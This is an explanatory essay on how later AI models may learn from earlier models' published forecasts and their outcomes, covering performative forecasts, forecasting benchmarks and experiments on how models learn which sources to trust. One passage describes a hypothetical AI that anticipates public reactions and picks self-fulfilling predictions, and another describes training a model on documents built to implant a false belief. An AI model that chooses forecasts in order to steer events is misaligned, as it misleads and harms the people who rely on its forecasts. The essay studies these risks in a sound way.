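# How later AI models learn from earlier models' published forecasts and their outcomes

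## Forecasts, outcomes and the text a later model learns from

AI systems now publish large numbers of forecasts about elections, interest rates, company results and wars, each with a probability. Many of these forecasts stay on the web after the event, often beside a note of what happened. AI developers train new models on text from the web, so a new model (the successor) can learn about forecasting partly from the forecasts that an older model (the predecessor) published.

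A forecast about people can change what they do, and when it does, its success is poor evidence that the forecaster anticipated the event. A later model that treats such successes as evidence of predictive skill may rely too much on AI forecasts or simply repeat the old numbers.

### Forecasts and scores

A forecasting question is a yes-or-no question about the future, with a rule for settling it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives an example dated July 1, 2026, about whether the first official estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter would be higher than the first estimate for the previous quarter, which was 0.6%. The rule names the source that settles the question, in this case an Office for National Statistics release on August 13. A forecast is a probability that the answer will be yes. The resolution is the answer,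 recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no once the outcome is known. A forecast record is a collection of published forecasts and their resolutions.

The standard way to grade such forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau, and forecasters still use a version of it. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, so a lower score is better.

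Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen. Each of the eight costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, each of the other two costs (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and the average is (0.32 + 1.28) / 10 = 0.16. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, gives as the score of an uninformed forecast. Answering 100% every time would have scored 0.20. (Brier's original formula added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as modern ones.)

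The error is squared so that forecasters score best, on average, by stating an event's true chance. If that chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero when p equals q and grows as the forecast becomes too extreme or too cautious. This assumes that the forecast doesn't affect q.

Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives 80% happen 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. The forecaster with eight out of ten is calibrated, as far as ten events can show. Brier also tabulated 85 rain forecasts that were badly calibrated. When the forecast was 80% or higher, it rained only half the time.

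Two forecasters can be about equally accurate and still differ in calibration. Wang and colleagues sorted each AI model's forecasts into ten bands by probability and compared the average forecast in each band with the share of its events that happened. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but the average gap was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, however. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

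### How old forecasts get into new models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is first trained to predict text. Its developers collect writing, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this across trillions of tokens is called pretraining.

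A model can learn from forecasts and their outcomes without anyone labeling the passages true or false. If pages containing an AI forecast usually go on to report that the event happened, training makes the model more likely to predict such a report after a forecast, because doing so predicts the text better.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the whole process of collecting training data to a camera. Events leave traces on the internet, developers scrape and filter those traces, and the model learns to predict what the camera shows. The model cannot learn in this way about events that left no trace in the text. Hubinger and colleagues also expect the training text to contain predictions by past models, so a later model would learn from its predecessor's forecasts too.

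A model's training cutoff is the date its training text ends. Wang and colleagues list cutoffs of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both models came out that September, but neither could have learned the August growth figure from text within its stated cutoff. The training text of a successor with a cutoff at the end of 2026 could include the question, an earlier model's forecast and the official figure. Wang and colleagues designed their benchmark to produce new questions because a set expires once developers train models on text from after its date.

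A model can have more than one cutoff date. After pretraining, developers train it further on smaller sets of material, which can be more recent. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pretraining data runs to September 2025 and later training data to May 2026. Several Chinese developers state no cutoff in the sources the review examined.

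Even a stated cutoff may be wrong by a few weeks. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a 2024 version of its GPT-4o model. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15 of that year. They acknowledge that the model may have guessed, since in October the press had discussed a possible visit.

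Pretraining also does not have to present texts in chronological order. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, the model has to infer a text's date. It may be trained on news of an event long before it is trained on the forecast.

Human forecasts already raise a version of the problem. In May 2023, people on the betting site Manifold Markets began wagering on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model with access to such pages could copy the crowd's forecast. If it did, a finding that the model matches human forecasters would be circular. They argue that such copying is hard to rule out, but do not show how often it happens.

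### An invented bank run

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton describes how a prediction can produce its own success. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that prompts behaviour that makes it true. In his example, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the rumour is true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, notes that the bank was fictitious. Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. He contrasts self-fulfilling prophecies with predictions in astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

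Here is a version with an AI, also invented. On March 1 a well-known AI system publishes a forecast giving an 80% chance that Harbour Bank will lose a quarter of its deposits within a month. The bank is sound, and the chance would have been 10% if nobody had seen the forecast. Newspapers repeat the figure. Some depositors believe it and withdraw their money, while others think it absurd but expect their neighbours to believe it, so they try to withdraw first. By March 20 the bank has lost 30% of its deposits, and the question resolves yes.

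The forecast's Brier score of 0.04 looks excellent. If the forecast had not been published, the bank would have had a 90% chance of keeping its deposits, and in that case the score would have been 0.64.

This can happen even if the depositors are acting sensibly. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who hears a forecast that share prices will drop is better off selling, even though everyone would prefer prices to rise. People also have some reason to heed AI forecasts. On 54 questions that Wang and colleagues matched to Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, the leading AI systems with access to search were about as accurate as the market price.

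A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the chance of the event it is about. Publication can also make the predicted event less likely, which Merton called the "suicidal prophecy". *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road and thereby fills it with cars. The survey traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would disturb the economy it described. It also describes how two other economists in 1954 distinguished public predictions from private ones, which do not have this effect.

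The Harbour Bank forecast could also have prevented the outcome it predicted. Suppose the central bank sees the 80% figure and announces an emergency loan on March 2. The depositors stay, the question resolves no, and the forecast scores 0.64 even if the danger was real. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, describe the same problem in hospitals, where a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early, the patient recovers, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, adds that accurate predictions that fail to come true for this reason can erode trust in later ones. A record of performative forecasts can therefore make a forecaster look worse than it was, as well as better.

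### What the successor might learn

A developer who scrapes the web at the end of the year would find the page about Harbour Bank, with the question, the date, "80%" and "resolved: yes", along with news stories with headlines about the AI that foresaw the run. One of the stories may include an interview with a depositor who left because of the forecast, but most of the text gives only the number and the outcome. Even a page that described every withdrawal could not show what the depositors would have done without the forecast. Xie and colleagues make this point about operational logs in general, which can list the actions that followed a prediction but not what would have happened without those actions.

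Merton expected people to draw the wrong conclusion from such evidence, since "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". Nobody has to cite the events to a successor model, because the text it learns from already contains the forecast and its fulfilment together.

The successor may come to trust AI forecasts too much. If it learns that events tend to follow when an AI gives them a high probability, it may later treat an AI forecast as stronger evidence than it is. This mistake may not be visible in the statistics. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a predictor can move outcomes so that they match its own probabilities, and that someone looking only at the resulting data might take it for "just a great predictor". A model is unlikely to learn this pattern from one bank's case, but it might from many similar pages.

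The successor may also repeat old numbers. Asked about deposits at another bank, it may answer with something near 80% because that figure appeared beside similar questions in its training text. This could happen even if it doesn't generally treat AI forecasts as reliable. The closest experiments put the earlier forecast in the model's prompt instead. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports a test in which three models from the DeepSeek R1 family received the current average of human forecasts along with the news. Adding the average did not measurably improve how well they revised their forecasts. This gives some reason not to assume that models always rely on the figures they see, but it doesn't show whether their answers moved towards the human average. The test also doesn't show how a number affects a model that saw it in training.

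A later model could also become overconfident. If forty newspaper stories repeat a forecast and a later article quotes those stories, one source can look like dozens. A model that counts them separately might put the next bank's danger at 95% when the evidence supports a much lower figure. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests a short-term version of this error. In each of three rounds, a model received one report derived from AI output and up to three simulated human retellings, none with any new evidence. Training models to take account of provenance, meaning where a report came from and which earlier reports it derives from, cut the resulting drift and errors by roughly 65% to 91% on average, depending on the measure and the model. Here too, the repetition was in the model's input, not its training text.

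The Harbour Bank example does not require the earlier model to intend any effect. It may have published 80% as its best estimate, or by mistake, and a nervous public could still react to the forecast and a web scraper could still collect the resulting text for a later model's training. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a more alarming case, in which a model works out how the world will react and picks a self-fulfilling prediction. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post on the incentives in language-model training, argues that ordinary pretraining gives a model no reason to do this, because the text already exists and the model's guesses cannot change it. The post adds that this assumption partly fails once earlier models have written or influenced the text, and leaves the consequences open.

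Researchers have studied these links separately, but no known experiment follows the whole chain from an earlier model's published forecasts to a later model's forecasts. Xie and colleagues come closest. They argue that retraining models on outcomes that forecasts helped shape will mislead those models, and that testing against such outcomes can make self-fulfilling forecasts look like skill. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments and covers models that predict series of measurements, such as sales or electricity demand.

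Repeatedly retraining models on outcomes they have influenced does not inevitably produce a runaway error. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that if some part of the outcome is independent of the model, and retraining includes a suitable penalty on large predictions, the model's predictions settle into a fixed proportion to that part, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. For a bank, the independent part might be the quality of its loans. But the proof assumes that each new model learns from fresh outcomes under its immediate predecessor's predictions, whereas a language model learns from whatever people happened to write down.

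## Where AI forecasts and their outcomes are recorded

Much of the record of AI forecasts comes from organised competitions, which need a dated probability and an outcome to score anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of the largest, a benchmark called *ForecastBench*. Other collections come from the forecasting website Metaculus and from companies that build AI forecasters. Some of these collections list each forecast with its outcome, while in others the reader has to match the two.

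### ForecastBench

The benchmark originally had 1,000 questions in each round. The current version has 500, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. Half are "market questions", taken from betting and forecasting sites such as Polymarket. Software generates the other half, the "dataset questions", from public databases. One template is for questions about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

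A forecaster gives up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, each for a different date between a week and ten years away. The last outcomes for the July 2024 questions will therefore be known in 2034. A model trained before then can learn how the short-range forecasts turned out, but not the longest-range ones.

The institute publishes the forecasts under an open licence. By August 11, 2026, Dominus counted 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved, from 572 entries over 33 rounds. An entry is usually an AI model used in a particular way, for example with or without news articles.

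The institute's original design puts the forecasts, with any reasoning the model wrote, in one dataset and the questions and resolutions in another. Researchers can easily join the two, but a language model trained on them as separate documents would be less able to connect a forecast of 80% with the answer. Dominus used processed files, in which the rows for resolved questions are already identifiable, so what a later model could learn depends partly on which files a developer collects.

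When an entry skips a question, the benchmark fills the gap with 50%, so some rows aren't forecasts. Dominus removed those rows before counting, but a web scraper might not. Other rows have no clear author, because teams can enter anonymously under names such as "red-lizard" and "blue-turtle".

### Forecasts with written reasons

Metaculus began a series of tournaments for AI forecasting bots in July 2024. A bot's forecast counted only if the bot explained its reasoning in a comment on the question's page. Metaculus kept the comment private until forecasting closed and then made it public. The 2026 rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* still require an explanation with every forecast.

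These pages contain the question, the reasoning and eventually the outcome. The probability can be missing, since the sample code from 2024 did not attach the bot's latest forecast to its comment. But the standard prompt in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* requires the model to end its answer with a probability, so a bot that posts its whole answer also posts the number. If a scraper copies the page after forecasting closes but before the event, the copy will contain a forecast but no outcome.

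In the Spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, which would have produced about 51,000 explanations if every bot had answered every question. Metaculus (2026) describes three such tournaments a year, with 300 to 500 questions each, and a two-week contest of about 60 questions that repeats continuously. Metaculus also runs the major AI models on most of the open questions on its site.

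Metaculus has also published summaries that include the professionals' forecast, the bots' forecast, quotations from both, and a line headed "Did it happen?" One question was about how AI bots would do in Metaculus's Quarterly Cup contest. The professionals gave 0.7%, the bots gave 81%, and the answer was yes. The bots' Brier score was about 0.04 and the professionals' about 0.99. Metaculus explains that the professionals had relied too much on early contest rankings, which had bots in 277th and 299th place. The forecasting bots had failed to find those rankings and were optimistic about AI progress. A later model that learned only the numbers would miss that the bots did well partly because they lacked a relevant fact.

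FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, released a dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. It has 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events between October and December 2025. Each row contains a question, pages of research, a forecast and the outcome.

AI can also resolve forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later. Metaculus automates both steps in its two-week contests and expects the results to be slightly noisier. If an automated system resolves a question incorrectly, a later model may learn the error as a fact.

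None of these competitions requires data on whether anyone acted on a forecast, so a record can be complete without showing which forecasts influenced the outcomes they predicted.

### From clear defeats to near parity

In the first ForecastBench comparison, the best AI model was about as accurate as the general public and less accurate than superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. The model had a Brier score of 0.122, where lower is better. The median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the median forecast of 39 superforecasters scored 0.096.

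Two years later the gap had nearly closed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would arise by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute described them as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

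Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions, because they often concern one-off events that call for judgment. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes this distinction in its reply, *Not So Fast*, because a market question such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup can be settled from a sports database.

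Good Judgment's main objection is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The human score for market questions is based on 57 resolved questions, and the AI entries in Dominus's data answered none of them. Dominus tested whether the humans had received an easier mix of questions, using how close the market prices were to certainty as the measure of difficulty, and found almost no effect. This test addresses one possible bias, but it doesn't measure how well the same people would do on the 2026 questions.

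Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. This is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine-day exercise the organisers let them see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions. But they could not revise their forecasts over the following months, as superforecasters normally do.

An AI forecaster that matches or beats people may also still not beat the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and some entries' forecasts stay very close to it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than that price. After a correction for the large number of tests, none was significantly more accurate.

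Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by recruiting professional forecasters, who have excellent records on its site, for each comparison. It combines ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and the best ten bots' forecasts into another, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b / h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to the correct answer. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate. The bots would score about −20 if they gave the correct answer a probability of 41% and the professionals gave it 50%.

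| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. Its p-value is 0.935, so there is almost no evidence that either team was better. The change since spring is also too small to be significant. The apparent decline between 2024 and mid-2025 may be misleading, because Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and the professionals' lead tends to be larger on those. Individual professionals still did well in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

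### Old defeats

A later model trained on all this text would have more defeats than draws in its training data. The six scores in the table average −9.9, which describes the bots of late 2026 poorly because the old results, though correct, are for older models.

Newer text has the same bias to some extent, because weak bots write as many explanations as strong ones. In Summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the team of the best ten. A random sample of bots' comments would come mostly from forecasters worse than the bots that matched the professionals.

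Commentary also goes out of date. A Metaculus headline from October 2025 reads "Pros Maintain Clear Lead". In July 2026 Good Judgment was still citing a Metaculus statement that its professionals had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", which does not fit the spring result. In 2025 the forecaster de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville has since worked with an AI forecasting company, and by August 2026 thought the models were close (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

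A later model could learn from such text to trust AI forecasts too little. It might avoid this mistake if the text gives dates and names the models, since it could then learn that AI forecasters have improved. But many passages refer only to "bots" or "AI". These competitions do not test how much a trained model would discount old results.

A forecaster can appear to get better or worse without making any new forecasts. On March 4, 2026, ForecastBench's leaderboard switched from the Brier score, where lower is better, to an index where higher is better. The superforecasters' index for market questions then dropped from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts.

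Dominus traces the drop to the way the index allows for difficult questions. It takes the forecaster's average Brier score and subtracts the score of the market price on the same questions. For the superforecasters the result is −0.0173. It then adds C, the market price's average Brier score over all the resolved market questions, and converts the sum into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + C))

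Between April and August, C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 because market prices were less accurate on the questions added in that period. This lowered the superforecasters' index. A later model given the two index values without the formula could easily infer that human forecasters were getting worse.

### Retold successes

News stories about individual forecasts could teach a later model to trust AI forecasts too much. Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen. If newspapers report all 80 successes but only five of the 20 misses, 94% of the reported forecasts will have come true. A model that learned only from those stories would treat the AI's 80% forecasts as much more reliable than they were, even though the AI was perfectly calibrated and every story was accurate.

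It isn't known how strongly the press favours successful AI forecasts, but it's easier to see how a claim about AI skill gets stronger as people repeat it. The institute's July article has "likely" in its title and lists several reasons for caution. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited it, along with results from another contest, to support the statement that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". Dominus similarly objects less to the institute's claim than to what happens to the number once others quote it.

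Spectacular failures get attention too. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of mathematical problems) that year, which he counts as a failure. Dull results, such as a 10% forecast of something that didn't happen, are the most likely to disappear. These results matter for calibration and are common. In the Spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no.

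Large competitions add another kind of selection, because a few of their hundreds of entrants will do well by luck and attract the attention. Before correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, beat the market price they were shown. Luck alone would have produced about two. Dominus still takes both results seriously because other people had singled out these entries weeks earlier. In Cassi's case, that earlier selection is weaker evidence against luck than it seems, because the institute had chosen the system for its position on the same leaderboard.

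The two biases may not cancel out. A later model could learn from tournament reports that bots usually lose to professionals, and from news stories that AI forecasts quoted by journalists usually come true. It might then give AI forecasts too little weight when asked to compare forecasters and too much when reading a news article.

### Whether developers train on these records

ForecastBench offers developers its forecasts and explanations for fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. Under its consent form, human participants' answers may also be used to train AI systems. Some developers deliberately train models on resolved questions.

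Metaculus advertises its benchmark as free of contamination because nobody can train a model on answers that don't exist yet. This protects the test while the questions are open, but it doesn't keep the questions, forecasts and answers out of later models' training text.

A developer could keep AI forecasts and their outcomes out of training data with a date filter, which discards text from after a chosen day, but the next model will usually have a later cutoff and so could still include them. Developers could also filter for an exclusion string, a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in their files so that developers can find and remove them. Filtering for this string would remove the original files but miss a newspaper story or blog post that repeats the forecasts without it.

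Open licences and consent forms allow developers to train on these records, but an outsider can't tell from them whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, for example, learned from ForecastBench's files, from articles about those files or from neither.

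## How a language model learns which sources to believe

During pretraining, a language model has to use patterns in the text to learn which sources to trust, because nobody gives it a list of reliable ones. Experiments with invented sources have found that models can do this, although the effect is small in some settings and absent in others.

Here, "trust" means the extent to which a source's statements change a model's later answers. It doesn't imply that the model feels confidence.

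### Why prediction rewards reliable sources

Training lowers a number called the loss. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

Suppose a page gives an AI forecast of 80% and ends with either "resolved: yes" or "resolved: no", and half of all questions resolve yes. A model that ignores the forecast gives each ending 50%, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If events with an 80% forecast really happen 80% of the time, a model that uses the forecast does better:

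−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

If those events happen only half the time, using the forecast raises the average loss to about 0.92. Training therefore pushes the model to rely on the first forecaster and ignore the second, as long as something in the text, such as a name, distinguishes them.

Relying on a forecast lowers the loss just as much if the forecast caused the outcome, as at Harbour Bank.

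When the forecast and the outcome are in different documents, the model can't look back at the forecast while it predicts the outcome. The forecast then helps only if earlier training stored it in the model's internal numbers, called parameters. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) defines a model as having internalized a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. A model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell a visitor to go to Rome to see it. Statements from some sources are more useful to internalize because they help to predict more of the remaining text. A Wikipedia article, for example, probably helps more than a post on the forum 4chan.

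### An experiment with random tags

In work first circulated in 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked whether a model would internalize new statements more readily if they came from a source that had been right before. They invented two sources so that the model's existing knowledge of real ones would not affect the results.

The researchers took the names of 4,000 famous people from a database and wrote six questions about each person, such as when the person was born and what they did. Then they replaced the names with random aliases. For example, one question might be "What did xyz do?", with the answer "queen".

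Other passages linked an alias to a name. Each contained a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where the tag was a random six-character string that stood for the source. One tag always came with the right name and the other always came with a wrong one. For example, a passage with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates while the questions about "abc" described someone who had lived in the UK.

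In the first stage, they fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on these statements and on questions with answers. About 1,000 people had statements with the reliable tag, and another 1,000 had statements with the unreliable one. Each statement and question was a separate document, so the model had to combine information across documents. They held back one question about each person for testing. Compared with its answers about people for whom it had seen no statement, the model's answers were better for people with correct statements and slightly worse for people with false ones, so it had absorbed some of the false statements too.

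The second stage used new people and new aliases, with about 320 people for each tag. This time there were no questions, and the statements were correct under both tags. The model later did better on questions about the people whose statements had carried the reliable tag. If it had ignored the tags, it should have learned about both groups equally well.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because they used ordinary training with no special procedure for judging sources. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, changing the tags, aliases and division of the people each time. The difference was small but statistically clear on the ordinary questions, and considerably larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

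The loss argument explains the first stage better than the second. In the second stage, no questions rewarded the model for internalizing one tag's statements more than the other's, and the training losses for the two kinds of statement were nearly identical. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that after the first stage, learning a statement with the reliable tag also improves the model's answers about the person it describes. They measured the direction in which training on each piece of text would change the parameters. The directions for a statement and for questions about the same person were more similar with the reliable tag than with the other tag, even before the model had trained on any of those statements. They don't know what causes this difference.

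The smallest Pythia model with a noticeable effect had 1 billion parameters, and the effect was stronger in larger ones. Size may matter partly because the test requires some knowledge of history. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't identify the statement about "abc" as wrong. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the larger versions of GPT-Neo also showed the effect.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied the share of the reliable tag's statements that were correct, and made the same share of the unreliable tag's statements false. At 50%, the tags carried no information and the model treated them alike. As the share rose, the model favored the reliable tag more. At 95%, it absorbed the reliable tag's false statements more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though its training data included answers that contradicted those false statements. A model can therefore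 be more likely to learn a source's errors if the source is usually right.

### Results that are harder to explain

The effect depended on word order, and the name generally had to come last. When the alias came after the person's name, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the model did very badly on the direct question and the tag made no difference. When the order was alias, name, tag, the tag again had no effect on the direct question but had a weak effect on the ordinary questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

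A third tag first appeared in the second stage, so it had no record. Yet on the direct question the model did better with people introduced by this tag than with those introduced by the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The two-stage experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to trust one source more than another, but weaker evidence that it learns to trust a source with a good record more than one with no record.

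The replications also had mixed results. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count T5-3B, a model with a different design, as a success in their main text. But when they trained it in two stages on questions about books and films, neither the first-stage difference nor the later effect seemed to appear. A much smaller language model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed the effect weakly, and an image-recognition network given a pattern of pixels in place of a tag also showed it. So the effect doesn't require pretraining on web text, or even language. But every dataset was artificial, and they leave it to future work to find the effect in the kind of data that developers use.

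### Later tests with newspapers and institutions

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) later tested sources that look more like real ones in *Formality is Favored*. They made up 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of them, each beginning with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers were in two groups, and biographies from one group always contradicted those from the other. For some of the people, the model also saw biographies that named no newspaper, most of which matched one group's version. For the others, it saw only the two conflicting versions.

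After fine-tuning on this text, Llama 2 tended to believe the newspapers that the extra biographies supported, even about people who had no extra biography. This preference was stronger when the support was more lopsided, and absent when the support was evenly split.

In another version, all the biographies came from one newspaper, but only those in volumes below 1,000 had support elsewhere. The model learned to use the volume number to judge which biographies to believe. A later model might similarly use dates or version numbers to discount the results of older AI forecasters.

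Li, Cao and colleagues also found that pretrained models already prefer some styles of text to others. Llama 2 favoured facts written in newspaper style over facts written like a novel in 64% of comparisons. The preference disappeared after further training in which other text supported the two styles equally, and it reversed when nine in ten supporting texts agreed with the novel-style versions. The people described were invented, so none of this text was true or false in the usual sense, and the model was learning which source agreed with most of the other text.

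The main evidence against a large role for sources comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 AI-written documents that supported a false claim, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents to vary their apparent credibility. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited believable fictional ones, and a third removed all such references. These changes made no difference to how far the model accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce acceptance on some tests, but it changed more than how authoritative the text seemed.

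This doesn't necessarily contradict the tag experiment. Slocum and colleagues changed how credible the sources looked without first teaching the model that some sources had been right more often. Repetition may also have outweighed the effect of the sources, since thousands of documents repeated the claim and agreed with one another. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency among the documents and direct support for the claim mattered much more than apparent credibility. If that holds for forecasts, the source should matter most for forecasts that appear only a few times in the training text.

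*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests a way to understand the positive results by treating a source's reliability as a hidden cause, which the model infers because it explains many scattered passages. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues that found the same preference for reliable sources. If models infer reliability this way, a later model could learn how good AI forecasters are without seeing a table of Brier scores, by drawing on thousands of pages that mostly mention only one forecast or one outcome each.

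### From tags to forecasts

None of these training experiments used probability forecasts, but the tag experiment has a fairly close counterpart in a forecast record.

| Tag experiment | Forecast record |
|---|---|
| Random tag | A label such as "AI forecast", or a model's name |
| Statement linking an alias to a person | The forecast |
| Questions and answers about the alias | The resolution, or news of the outcome |
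| New statements without any questions | Forecasts that were still open at the training cutoff |

Learned trust could have the largest effect in the last row. If a successor trained in 2027 had learned to trust AI forecasters, it might more readily internalize ForecastBench forecasts for 2034, before their outcomes are known.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found an equally strong effect when they replaced the two separate stages with a single mix of all the text, which is closer to how pretraining works. Word order could matter more. Li, Cao and colleagues found that when they moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. A sentence that begins "GPT-6 Astra gives an 80% chance" may therefore teach a model more about the forecaster than one that names the forecaster only at the end.

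A more basic difference is that a forecast is a probability. In the tag experiment a single question could show that a statement was false, whereas an 80% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Imagine two forecasters who both give 80% to a series of events. The first one's events happen 80% of the time and the second one's only 60% of the time. On average, each outcome from the first forecaster shifts the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct description by

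0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.09

so it would take an ideal observer about 33 outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 that this is the better forecaster. A language model would probably need more, because it has to find those outcomes across many documents and connect each one to the right forecast.

The form of the evidence also affects how much a model changes its estimate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models the results of coin tosses, either as a list or as a summary of how many had come up heads, which is the same evidence about the coin. When the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses rose by 10 percentage points, the three smallest models raised their estimates by only about 0.2 to 3.2 points. When they read the summary or a stated probability instead, their estimates mostly rose by 5 to 10 points.

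They then added new tosses to see how much the models' estimates would change. Depending on the model, the original 64 tosses carried the same weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the model had seen a list, and 9 to 151 when it had seen a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote down the counts in their reasoning, the original tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 new ones in either form. These models read the evidence in a prompt, so the result may not apply to training. But it gives a reason to doubt that a file of individual forecasts and a news story summarising it would have the same effect.

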